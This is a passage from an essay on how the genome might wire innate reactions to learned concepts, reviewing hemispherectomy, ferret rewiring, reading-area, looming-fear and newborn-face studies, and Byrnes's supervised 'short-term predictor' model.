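Sutskever's own example was hemispherectomy, an operation that removes or disconnects one hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had had the operation between the ages of three months and eleven years, and compared them with six matched adults and with scans of 1,482 others. They measured which parts of the cortex became more and less active together while the participants rested. A standard atlas that divides each hemisphere into 200 patches, grouped into seven networks, still fitted the patients' remaining hemispheres. Connections within each network had about normal strength, but those between networks were unusually strong. In four of the six patients, the average strength of connections between networks was above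 the 95th percentile of the large comparison group.

This is good evidence that the broad layout survives, but resting activity reveals little about what a region is doing. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* that this familiar resting pattern persists even in a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected and left in place.

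A later experiment comes closer to the social concepts Sutskever had in mind. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) showed the wordless Pixar film *Partly Cloudy* to three adults without a working right hemisphere and one without a left. In healthy viewers, the film activates one network for thinking about other people's beliefs and feelings, and another for thinking about their pain and other bodily states. The researchers drew 9 mm spheres around the positions where these networks normally respond most strongly and mapped the spheres onto each patient's remaining hemisphere. In all four patients, as in four healthy adults, activity was more closely matched within each network than between the two.

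This is only limited evidence that social thinking has a fairly dependable location, because the researchers looked only in the usual places and could not have found a network that had moved elsewhere. Two of the patients had their final operations at 15 and 20, but the two networks normally become distinct by age three, so their remaining hemispheres may have kept the half of each network that they already had. The patient who had surgery at three months is more informative. That patient's networks were also distinct, although activity was more strongly correlated across all the regions than in the other patients.

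Sutskever's claim that people keep their social desires after such operations is plausible, but this study did not test it directly. The patients made small talk and laughed at the researchers' jokes, and none had consistently impaired social or emotional abilities, though all described some everyday social difficulties, such as having few friends. The questionnaires covered anxiety, empathy and social skills, but did not measure how much the patients wanted other people's approval.

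### Blindness and the rewired ferrets

The visual cortex becomes active when blind people read Braille, which is evidence that it does something different in them. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer review, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of Braille errors, compared with pulses into the air. Makin and Krakauer reply that such pulses also affect other areas, and that the visual cortex may receive some touch signals in everybody, which simply become stronger when vision is missing.

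Even if the visual cortex does take on a new job, Turner's argument also requires the concept of a person to have moved, and activity in the visual cortex doesn't show that. A circuit that checks a particular brain location could help sighted people come to care about others, while blind people do so by another route. That would require two mechanisms where one might be enough, so Turner's conclusion is still reasonable, but blindness alone doesn't establish it.

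Ferrets provide a clearer case of cortex changing its function. On the ferrets' first day of life, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired auditory cortex developed groups of cells that responded most strongly to lines at the same angle, a basic feature of the primary visual cortex. But Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the real visual cortex.

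In a companion experiment, the researchers rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets treated signals from the rewired pathway as light. Destroying the ordinary visual relay on that side did not significantly change their performance. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect light on the affected side, though they could still detect sound.

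Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex was driving visual behaviour but point out that detecting a light is a simple task that doesn't require sensitivity to angles. They also think the experiment worked because the auditory and visual areas have similar basic circuits. Nobody knows whether the same would have happened if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

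Surgically rerouting the optic fibres in these ferrets changed the inputs to the auditory cortex without changing its location, and its function changed too. A gene that rewarded activity in the auditory cortex as a way of rewarding sounds would therefore work badly in these animals. This is a weak objection to the coordinates idea, because an evolved mechanism only has to work in brains that normally occur. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a region's inputs help determine its function. If inputs matter this much, a gene might do better to specify an address by its connections than by its coordinates.

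### Wiring that comes before reading

Connections can settle in advance roughly where the brain will handle a learned skill such as reading. People who can read have a patch of visual cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words. It is usually on the underside of the left hemisphere and appears in much the same place in most readers, even though writing is only a few thousand years old, which is too recent for evolution to have built an area for it.

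Saygin, Osher, Norton and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, tested whether earlier wiring explains where the word area develops. They scanned children at age five, before the children could read, and again at eight. Their methods included diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by measuring how water moves along them. The word area developed between the two scans, and Saygin and colleagues could predict its position in each child from that child's connections at age five.

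The pattern seems to be present almost from birth. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) analysed scans of babies less than a week old. Activity in the future word area already correlated more strongly with activity in the language regions than activity in neighbouring visual cortex did. Synchronised activity is only indirect evidence of a physical connection, but this result fits well with the fibre tracing in older children.

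Learning to read also changes connectivity. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* compared children in their first months of school and found that those who had begun to read had stronger connectivity with the emerging word area than those who had not. A scan of adult readers therefore cannot show whether the connections caused the word area or the word area caused the connections. The scans of newborns and five-year-olds are useful because they were taken before the children learned to read.

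Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza, who study how the brain stores knowledge, proposed in 2011 that the same principle applies to objects more generally. On their account, inborn connections link regions that deal with the same kind of thing. For example, a patch of visual cortex connected to the areas for grasping will tend to specialise in tools. This would also weaken Turner's argument from blindness, since somebody who has never seen anything could still have the connections that give a region its speciality.

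### Region, population and concept

A brain address can specify a region, a population of cells within it or, most precisely, the pattern of activity for a single concept. For reading, the region is the patch of cortex that will handle written words, and the population is the cells there that respond to a particular kind of word or letter string. An example of a concept's pattern is the activity that occurs when someone reads the word "funeral" and understands it. The wiring studies show that connections can determine the region before learning. They give no reason to think that anyone could predict the cell population or the pattern in a newborn, who may learn to read English or Arabic, or may never learn to read.

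The simplest version of Sutskever's idea fails because of this difference. Suppose a gene rewarded activity in the brain regions for thinking about other people's minds. Those regions would presumably be active both when Marblestone imagined LeCun admiring his explanation and when he imagined LeCun wincing at it. The reward would encourage him to think about other people's opinions without making him prefer favorable ones.

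Some brain regions have no obvious internal layout that a gene could use to locate particular cells. The piriform cortex, which processes smells, is in a known place and receives signals from known sources. But the review *Wider Than the Sky* describes incoming fibres as spreading across it in a seemingly random way, rather than forming orderly maps as they do in vision and hearing. A gene could fairly easily direct a connection to the piriform cortex, but it could not use position to find the cells that respond to one particular smell.

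The arithmetic of addresses shows how much work remains. Kliemann and colleagues' atlas divides the whole cortex into 400 patches. Choosing one of them takes

log₂(400) ≈ 8.6 bits,

out of the roughly 34 bits needed to pick out a single neuron among 16 billion. If the patches contained equal numbers of neurons, each would have about 40 million, and finding the right neuron among them would take another 25 bits. Those 25 bits are the ones that depend on what the person has learned.

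Still, 8.6 bits are useful if a learning circuit can find the remaining information. Suppose a circuit has to learn which neurons tend to be active just before an inborn shame reaction, and each irrelevant neuron has a one-in-a-million chance of seeming to fit by coincidence. A circuit that received signals from the entire cortex would have 16,000 false matches, while one connected to a single well-chosen patch would have 40. Real learning circuits are more complicated, but the general advantage should hold. The genome can connect the circuit to regions that usually deal with other people, and the circuit can then learn from experience which thought there precedes shame.

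A shortlist of this kind also works better in unusual brains. A circuit that received signals from the relevant regions in both hemispheres would still have something to learn from if one of them were lost. Such a circuit could tolerate displacements like the mirror-image pattern in Newport and colleagues' participants.

### Codes that change after learning

A concept's code can change after the concept has formed, although we have assumed otherwise so far. In what neuroscientists call representational drift, the set of cells that responds to something gradually changes even though the thing itself hasn't. For example, the mouse hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* describes earlier experiments in which place cells dropped in and out of the active group over weeks of visits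 to the same familiar environment.

In humans, the brain activity evoked by a taste may also change from day to day. In *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code*, researchers trained a computer program to identify a taste from the pattern of activity in a person's insula, a fold of cortex involved in taste. The program did worse when trained on one day's scans and tested on another's than when both came from the same day. The estimated effect was 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.237 and a *p*-value of 0.044.

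That result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the corresponding test for smells found no significant decline. A scanner also averages over very large numbers of neurons, so it detects changes in individual cells poorly. The experiment makes drift in the human taste code plausible, but it doesn't show how fast single neurons change.

Even slow drift could matter over a lifetime. Return to the overlap between a circuit's fixed weights and a concept's code, and suppose that the two match perfectly on the first day. Suppose also that random changes reduce the expected overlap by a constant factor *r* each day. After *t* days, the expected overlap is

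*r*ᵗ.

If *r* is 0.99, the overlap is about 0.37 after 100 days and 0.03 after a year. A daily change of 1 per cent would be hard to notice, but within a year the circuit would barely respond to the concept. The 0.99 is only an illustration, and some codes are much more stable. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses to smells stayed relatively stable over months, both in single neurons and across the wider population.

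*Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found that changes in an animal's behaviour and arousal, such as how much it runs, can alter activity across many brain areas and make a code appear to drift more than it does. None of these experiments followed a concept like death or social status, so we can't infer how fast the codes for such concepts drift from the results on tastes, smells and places.

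Where the code does drift, a connection that matched a concept perfectly in childhood could be useless a few years later, even if it still led to the right region. A circuit that kept learning could follow the code as it changed, provided it kept receiving feedback when its output was wrong.

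## What the genome can detect directly: fixed sensory and bodily signals

Unlike a learned concept, the taste of sugar produces brain activity whose location and pattern don't depend on learning. Genes encode the receptor protein that reacts to sugar and guide the nerve fibres that carry its signal to the brainstem. Neither step depends on what the child will later eat, so the signal arrives at much the same place, with much the same meaning, in nearly everyone. In the overlap calculation, *c* would be close to 1 for this signal, and natural selection could tune a circuit to respond to it.

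Turner accepts that the genome could wire a detector for cute faces to the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres carry signals out of the eye, and that the detector could trigger a reward. Each ganglion cell responds to light from one part of the visual field, and neighbouring cells send their fibres to neighbouring places in the superior colliculus. A circuit there can respond to a pattern of light without any information about what the animal has learned.

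Signals from inside the body are also fixed. A full stomach stretches nerve endings in its wall, and the vagus nerve carries their signals to the brainstem. Some cells in the hypothalamus respond to blood temperature. Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, allows hunger or cold to trigger an inborn reaction in an animal that has no concept of food or weather.

Which neurons carry a signal can become unpredictable a few synapses into the brain. Genes specify the smell receptors, for example, but the fibres carrying their signals scatter across the piriform cortex. An inborn disgust at the smell of rot would have to use the signal before it scatters, or use a branch that goes elsewhere. An innate cue detector is a genetically specified circuit that responds to a simple pattern in a sensory or bodily signal. The best-studied examples start in the eye.

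### How a growing shadow makes a mouse freeze

Mice freeze or run for shelter when a dark shape grows quickly above them. Researchers produce this reaction with the "looming test", in which a computer draws a dark disk on a grey background and rapidly expands it. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* credits the test to Yilmaz and Meister. The reaction can begin within 250 milliseconds. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* takes this speed as a sign that the brain does only limited processing first.

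Some geometry shows how little processing the task needs. Suppose a bird of width *s* is flying straight at the mouse from a distance *d* at speed *v*. While the bird is still far away, its angular size, the share of the visual field it takes up, is about *s*/*d*. This grows at a rate of *sv*/*d*². Dividing the size by its rate of growth gives

(*s*/*d*) ÷ (*sv*/*d*²) = *d*/*v*,

which is the time left before the bird arrives. The bird's width has cancelled out. A hawk 20 metres away and flying at 10 metres a second is two seconds from the mouse, and its image is growing by half its current size per second. A disk on a screen can grow at exactly the same rate. Mice may well use a cruder cue than this ratio, but a circuit that detected it would need no concept of a hawk, and it would have no way to tell the hawk from the disk.

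The detection starts inside the eye. Bohl, Gope and colleagues (2023), in *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses*, found that mice reacted to an expanding shape with moving edges but not to a screen that switched from light to dark. They traced the reaction to starburst amacrine cells, which help the retina detect motion. One group of ganglion cells then carries the looming signal out of the eye. According to *A retinoraphe projection regulates serotonergic activity and looming-evoked defensive behaviour*, the fibres of these cells branch to the superior colliculus and to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem that supplies serotonin. Active serotonin neurons there make the mouse less defensive, so when the looming signal inhibits them, the mouse becomes more defensive.

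The signal leaves the colliculus by more than one path. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, identified two groups of collicular neurons, one leading to escape and the other to freezing. *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues* describes earlier experiments that linked freezing to a path through the thalamus, and flight to a path into the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps produce defensive behaviour. The thalamic path continues to the amygdala. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, damage to the amygdala blocked the full range of defensive responses to looming.

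The amygdala result is awkward for Byrnes, who puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. He argues that visual signals reach it only after passing through at least one stage with locally random wiring. Those signals would be too scrambled for a hardwired detector to use, even if a learning circuit could cope with them. If he is right, the colliculus or a close neighbour must do the detecting, though the reaction could still depend on the amygdala. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he allows that some or all of the calculation may happen in the parabigeminal nucleus, next to the colliculus. The visual cortex can also play a part. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes experiments in which a flash of light made mice stop moving, and silencing cells in the visual cortex significantly weakened that reaction. So the two subsystems are less cleanly divided here than Byrnes's scheme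 suggests. Turner's argument doesn't depend on a clean division, because the looming route starts from a fixed sensor wherever it goes afterwards.

Evolution can also change the behaviour that a fixed detector triggers. *The neural basis of defensive behaviour evolution in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared how two closely related species of deer mice responded to the same looming stimulus. The species from dense vegetation mostly ran, while the one from open fields briefly froze. The stimulus activated the colliculus in both, but the periaqueductal grey played a different role in each. In *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts*, Karl Farrow, one of the lead researchers, told VIB that selection had adjusted the behaviour "without rewiring the senses". A mutation that strengthens the link from looming to running has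 a similar effect in every mouse that inherits it, because the looming signal means the same thing in all of them.

### Newborns and faces

*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975) tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow scrambled faces or a blank. Developmental psychologists largely ignored the result, partly because one-month-olds showed no such preference in other experiments.

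*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues, 1991) reported a replication, and *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) gives the details. The 24 babies were on average 37 minutes old. An experimenter held each baby on her lap and slowly moved a head-shaped white card along an arc. The card showed a face, a scrambled face or nothing. She had shuffled the cards and could see only their identical backs, so she did not know which one the baby was looking at. On average, babies turned their eyes 48 degrees to follow the face, 40 degrees for the scrambled face and 21 degrees for the blank.

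The differences were statistically significant, but most of the effect did not depend on the features being arranged as a face. The scrambled features accounted for 19 of the 27 degrees between the face and the blank, and putting them in the right places added the other 8.

Morton and Johnson also explain why the preference seems to vanish. When shown still pictures, 14 five-week-olds looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. In a separate experiment, the researchers slowly rotated older babies in a chair, so that they had to turn their heads to keep a picture in view. These babies showed the newborn's tracking preference again, and it declined during the second month. Morton and Johnson conclude that there are two mechanisms. An inborn one, CONSPEC, turns newborns towards face-like patterns. The other, CONLERN, learns what people look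 like and doesn't affect where a baby looks until about two months. On this account, the genome provides a bias in attention, and the baby later learns the concept of a face from what it has been looking at.

Even CONSPEC may be too specific. Newborns also prefer geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half, just as a face has two eyes above one mouth. In one experiment, they preferred a non-face pattern with its elements at the top to a face-like pattern placed low down. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* concludes that such general preferences could explain the attraction to faces without a face-specific mechanism. By three months, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, infants no longer prefer top-heavy patterns but still prefer faces. We would expect this if a learned concept had replaced a crude cue.

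It is less clear whether the newborn's cortex takes part. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* cites 2019 brain recordings by Buiatti and colleagues as evidence that cortical face areas are active in infants, alongside a faster route through the colliculus and amygdala. In *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, parts of the cortex responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm. But the response was stronger in babies a few hours older, so brief experience with faces may have helped produce it.

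Newborns learn quickly. In *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025) showed babies one woman's face for a minute and then mixed it with new faces and chessboards. Scalp electrodes recorded different responses to the familiar face and the new ones. Only 11 of the 23 babies provided usable recordings, at an average age of about five hours, and a chessboard differs from a face in too many ways to be a good comparison. But if one minute can change the response, then a cortical preference for faces at a day or two old is poor evidence of an inborn template. The nine-minute-old babies in Goren and colleagues' study, who had not seen a real face, are much better evidence that something is inborn, although their behaviour doesn't show where in the brain it is.

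Recordings from monkeys make the colliculus a plausible place for a face detector. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found that neurons there favoured faces within 50 milliseconds, well before the face areas of the cortex did. But when they inactivated the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, nearly all visual responses in the colliculus disappeared. The fast preference therefore depends on early visual cortex, at least in these monkeys, which weakens the idea of a face detector that works straight from the retina. This is less of a problem for the general account, because early visual cortex keeps the orderly layout of the retina, so a circuit could use a signal from there much more easily than one from an area that stores learned concepts.

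### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

An inborn cue can also affect what an animal learns to fear, even if the cue doesn't frighten the animal at first. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested 22 monkeys raised in a laboratory. To measure fear, they put an object in an open box and timed how long a monkey took to reach over it for food. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Before the experiment, the monkeys reached over toy snakes and artificial flowers about as quickly as over wooden blocks.

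The monkeys then watched videotapes of another monkey behaving fearfully. The researchers had filmed this monkey reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the tapes so that both groups saw the same display of fear, but one group saw it directed at smaller toy snakes and the other at flowers. After 12 sessions, the snake group hesitated over toy snakes and showed distress, while the flower group still reached for the food without trouble. In a second experiment with 20 monkeys, the tapes taught monkeys to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

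Psychologists call fears of this kind prepared. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) attributes them to an evolved fear module, a dedicated circuit centred on the amygdala that ancient dangers activate automatically. A simpler explanation is that the fear-learning system treats all objects alike, but the visual system pays extra attention to long, winding shapes, so an animal has more chances to connect a snake with fear.

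Cook and Mineka have some evidence against the simpler explanation that snakes attract more attention in every situation. If they did, toy snakes should also have been better signals for a reward, but in earlier work monkeys learned about as quickly with flowers. The flowers were also brighter than the dull toy snakes, at least to human eyes. But snakes might attract extra attention only when another monkey looks frightened. The experiment could not check this because the television blocked the experimenters' view, so they could not systematically record how the monkeys behaved while the tapes played.

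A detector for a long, winding shape would be enough for both explanations, whether its output goes to a fear circuit or to one that directs the eyes, so the genome does not need to refer to the concept of a snake. In the experiment, the shape alone did not frighten the monkeys, who became afraid of toy snakes only after seeing another monkey's fear. One of the two frightened monkeys on the tapes had grown up in a laboratory and had also learned the fear by watching others.

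### How often a simple detector is wrong

According to Byrnes, innate visual detectors respond to simple patterns of blobs and moving textures. On his account, an inborn spider detector would wrongly respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it would miss a venomous spider that had an unusual shape and was sitting still.

Yu and colleagues could use activity in the monkey colliculus to tell faces from other objects with about 80 per cent accuracy. Suppose a brain circuit is 80 per cent accurate for both faces and other objects, and 10 of the next 100 objects are faces. It will detect 8 of the faces, but it will also respond to 18 of the 90 other objects. So 18 of its 26 responses, or about 69 per cent, will be false alarms.

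Artificial stimuli can work better than natural ones, and ethologists call those that do supernormal stimuli. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded 605 neurons, of which 216 responded to the pictures. Three dark blobs on a bright oval produced faster responses than photographs of real faces, and blurring the pictures made no difference. The responses to the blobs were not stronger, so this is only a mild case. Laboratory mice may provide another example, since they seem to freeze more at a disk on a screen than at the smell of a predator. *The neural circuits of innate fear* suggests they do this because keeping still helps against a bird that hunts by sight.

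Such a poor detector can still be worth having if its mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the chance that a looming shape really is a hawk, *M* the cost of ignoring a hawk and *F* the cost of a needless dash. Running is the better choice whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If being caught is a thousand times worse than a wasted dash, the mouse should run even when the chance of a hawk is only 1 in 1,000. Selection would then favour a detector whose alarms are nearly all false. These false alarms matter more when the detector also supplies the ground-truth signal for a learning circuit, because the circuit then learns from labels that are often wrong.

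Some of these circuits are less crude than others. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found that one group of neurons quickly responded more strongly to threatening expressions, and a largely separate group responded more strongly to fearful ones after a delay. Simple cues about other members of the species could therefore indicate more than their presence. But an expression is a visible pattern, unlike a thought about somebody's opinion.

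### Kulveit's objection: the body as a go-between

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, points out that evolution had built elaborate control systems long before there was a cortex. Growing a single cell into an elephant with a reliable shape takes a great deal of regulation, and organisms without any neurons find food and avoid danger. The genome must therefore already have specified many of the states that matter to an animal, such as being fed or safe, and the chemical and bodily machinery for reaching them. Kulveit thinks Turner's essay starts from the wrong picture of what evolution had to work with, because it includes only raw sensory signals and a cortex full of unlabelled concepts.

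Kulveit argues that when the cortex evolved, evolution did not need to locate those goals again among the cortex's concepts, because it could connect the new tissue to the old control systems, whose variables reach the cortex through interoception. The cortex receives hunger as one more incoming signal, after an older system has done the difficult computation.

The next step relies on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts its own inputs and learns from its errors. If those inputs include hunger, fear and arousal, the cortex has to learn which things in the world precede them. Kulveit adds an idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that evolution can hold some predictions fixed. A brain that always expects not to be hungry will act to make that true, and will come to care about whatever counts as food. The concepts that matter for survival are then connected to the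 old circuits by default, because those concepts exist partly to predict the circuits.

Kulveit's example is seeing a lion. The cortex recognises the lion, older circuits release chemicals into the body, and the resulting sensations return to the cortex and become part of the experience. He thinks anyone can confirm this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their body reacts. He concludes that the genome can access many important mental models this way, including those involved in sex and love for family. He is not sure whether to call this access direct or indirect.

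The claim about evolutionary history has good support. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that mammalian brains elaborated older circuits and added new ones, and that many ancient circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem are still essential. On this view, the cortex affects behaviour through older motor centres. This is a viewpoint article about how behaviour is controlled, so it doesn't test whether the cortex learns concepts by predicting bodily signals.

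Turner agreed with much of the objection, including that evolution had a fairly rich set of bodily variables to build on, and later said that his essay should have discussed them. But he did not see how they made love for family much easier to specify, and he thought family was one of the easier cases anyway. He expected some of the binding that Kulveit describes to occur, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts. Kulveit's reply, if there was one, did not settle the matter.

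The example of the armed stranger doesn't show which of the two views is right, because Turner also expects adults to have bodily reactions to learned ideas. He thinks experience builds those links. A more informative case would be a bodily reaction to an abstract idea the first time someone grasped it, before any experience had paired the idea with the reaction.

Kulveit's account also needs something to trigger the bodily state first. The cortex can learn that lions precede fear only if fear has occurred around lions, or around something it treats as similar. An innate cue such as sudden movement could trigger that fear, as could pain or another person's scream. Even after the cortex learns the link, the old circuit fails Turner's strict test because it responds to arousal, and a racing heart accompanies exams and a run upstairs as well as lions. The learned connections determine which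 thoughts produce the arousal.

Kulveit shows that the genome has much better signals to work with than patches of light and dark. Hunger combines information from several organs, and a circuit that learns to predict it can come to respond to menus and supermarkets. How well this works for a concept depends on how reliably a bodily state accompanies it. Food and physical danger have such a state, and sexual attraction probably does too. Shame, Marblestone's example, also has one, but some earlier event must have triggered that state in the right situations. A sunk cost has no bodily state of its own, so learning to predict bodily states would not distinguish it from other disappointments.

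## Predictors trained by innate reactions

A golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" often flinches before any ball arrives. No gene refers to golf, yet the word has become connected to an inborn reaction. Byrnes uses this case in *The “short-term predictor”* (revised 2026) to introduce the kind of circuit that he thinks makes such connections. He proposes that the genome gives a learning circuit two fixed links to the flinch reaction. One lets the circuit trigger a flinch, and the other sends it a signal whenever something has hit the golfer in the face. The genome can specify both links because they run between places that are much the same in everyone. The circuit then learns from experience which of its many inputs should trigger the flinch.

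Byrnes calls those inputs the context. They might include thousands of lines from the cortex, most of them irrelevant. The circuit as a whole is a predictor, and its output is the prediction that a flinch is about to be needed. The supervisor is the ground-truth signal, which arrives a fraction of a second later.

### How a predictor learns

In Byrnes's simplest version, the predictor tracks which context lines are unusually likely to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does, and strengthens their connections to the output. A standard formula called the delta rule does roughly this. Let **x** be the list of activity levels on the context lines and **w** the list of connection strengths, or weights. The output is **w** · **x**, the same kind of sum as the overlap between a circuit and a concept's code. When the supervisor signal *s* arrives, the weights change as follows:

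**w** ← **w** + η(*s* − **w** · **x**)**x**

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what the output should have been and what it was. The learning rate η sets how much of that error one experience corrects. Because the formula multiplies the error by **x**, only the weights of active lines change. Byrnes thinks real synapses could do something similar by strengthening or weakening according to the activity of the context, output and supervisor neurons.

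Unlike a circuit with fixed weights, a predictor doesn't have to match a concept's code **u** in advance. Its weights start at zero, and each experience of the concept adds a multiple of **u** to them. If η is 0.5, **u** has length 1 and the supervisor sends 1 each time, the concept produces an output of 0.5 after one experience, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five, regardless of the direction of **u**. An unrelated concept typically produces almost no output.

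A predictor also learns faster than a circuit that receives only rewards, because it doesn't have to find the right output by trial and error. Byrnes argues that evolution will probably use supervised learning wherever a suitable signal exists. Many problems have no such signal. For example, when a mathematician's proof fails, no signal inside or outside the brain specifies the correct next line.

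The predictor must first learn from some blows to the face, whereas an innate detector for looming shapes works from birth. Byrnes notes that a brain can have both.

### Five encounters with a spider

In the spider case, the innate detector trains the predictor. Suppose a child has a circuit that responds to small dark shapes skittering nearby by triggering a flinch and sending the predictor a supervisor signal of 1. For now, suppose it sends 0 the rest of the time. The child has already learned the concepts of spiders and of the family's cellar, and each concept has one context line, which carries 1 when the child is thinking of that concept. The learning rate is 0.5, both weights start at zero, and an output above 0.6 triggers a flinch even without the detector.

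| Encounter | Active concepts | Output | Supervisor | New "spider" weight | New "cellar" weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs across the cellar floor | spider, cellar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The cellar is empty | cellar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A spider runs across a garden table | spider | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The cellar is empty again | cellar | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| A spider runs along the bath | spider | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

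Now suppose somebody at school tells the child, "There is a spider behind you." The innate detector has nothing to respond to, but the words activate the concept of a spider, the predictor outputs 0.875, and the child flinches. This works only if seeing a spider and hearing about one activate some of the same neurons. Some human concept cells respond to both a picture and the matching written name, which suggests that such overlap occurs.

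Patel objected that the predictor was never supervised on the sentence. Marblestone replied that it doesn't need to be, because its inputs are much richer than the innate detector's. He describes the predictor as a classifier for the question "Am I about to flinch?" It can use whatever the cortex has learned, including the word "spider", a book about spiders or a room where they often appear.

A predictor can become more accurate than the innate detector that trains it, provided the detector responds only rarely to any one kind of harmless thing. Suppose that in a year a child sees 10 spiders and 500 dead leaves blowing about. The detector responds to 6 of the spiders and 10 of the leaves, so most of its alarms are false. If the learning rate is low, the predictor's weight for each concept settles near the detector's average response to it, which is 0.6 for spiders and 0.02 for leaves. The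 child would then hardly react to the thought of a leaf. But if the detector responds to nearly every centipede, the concept of a centipede will also gain a large weight, because the predictor gets no other signal that those responses are mistakes.

The table also depends on the child having seen the cellar without a spider and a spider outside the cellar. If the child had seen the two only together, both weights would have reached 0.5 after the first encounter. The combined output would then have been the correct value, 1, so learning would have stopped with the child as wary of the cellar as of the spider.

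### Keeping daydreams out

The table assumes the child was thinking about the spider. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes considers someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs through the corner of their view. The innate detector responds, but the active context is still the daydream. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule would raise the weight on "Taylor Swift" from 0 to 0.5 in a single step, and the next thought of her would come close to causing a flinch.

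Byrnes proposes that the brain prevents this by controlling attention. The innate detector triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes, head and body towards the spider. He thinks the reflex also forces the cortex to attend to what the eyes see. During a daydream, some higher visual areas can represent a new dress while the eyes point at a swamp. Once attention shifts to the swamp, activity in those areas has to fit the incoming image. So the reflex ends the daydream, the spider concept becomes active, and the predictor updates that concept's weight while the supervisor signal is still on.

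The second part of the proposal is a variable learning rate. The predictor keeps producing outputs while someone is imagining or remembering things, but its weights change only while they are paying attention to what they see. In the formula, the learning rate η is 0.5 during attentive looking and 0 during a daydream. This keeps idle thoughts from overwriting useful associations. It also makes the orienting reflex more important, because if the predictor did learn a false association with Taylor Swift, later harmless daydreams about her could not correct it.

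People generally feel that they keep seeing while they daydream, which seems to count against the proposal. Byrnes replies that the gaps in attention may last only a fraction of a second and that people are bad at noticing them. In change blindness, for example, people miss large changes in a scene they believe they are watching. It is therefore hard to confirm or reject the proposal by introspection. Byrnes is less sure of it than of the predictors themselves, which he calls "rock-solid in my mind". He suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine helps to direct attention, and perhaps to set the learning rate, but says he doesn't know the details.

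### Imagined spiders and missing evidence

Setting the learning rate to zero during daydreams does not stop the child at school from unlearning the flinch, because the child is awake when the warning comes. The concept of a spider is active, but the child is looking at a wall, so the innate detector does not fire. If this counts as a supervisor signal of 0, the rule treats the flinch as an error and halves the spider's weight, from 0.875 to about 0.44. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so the next warning would not cause a flinch.

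Byrnes deals with this in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024). He suggests that the innate circuit usually accepts the predictor's output when it has no strong evidence of its own. It carries out the reaction that the predictor suggests and sends the same value back as the supervisor signal. He calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". In override mode, the innate circuit does have evidence, and it imposes its own value *g* instead:

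*s* = **w** · **x** when the innate circuit defers, and *s* = *g* when it overrides.

While the circuit defers to the predictor, the error is **w** · **x** − **w** · **x**, which is zero. The child flinches at the warning, but the spider's weight stays at 0.875 because there is no error to change it.

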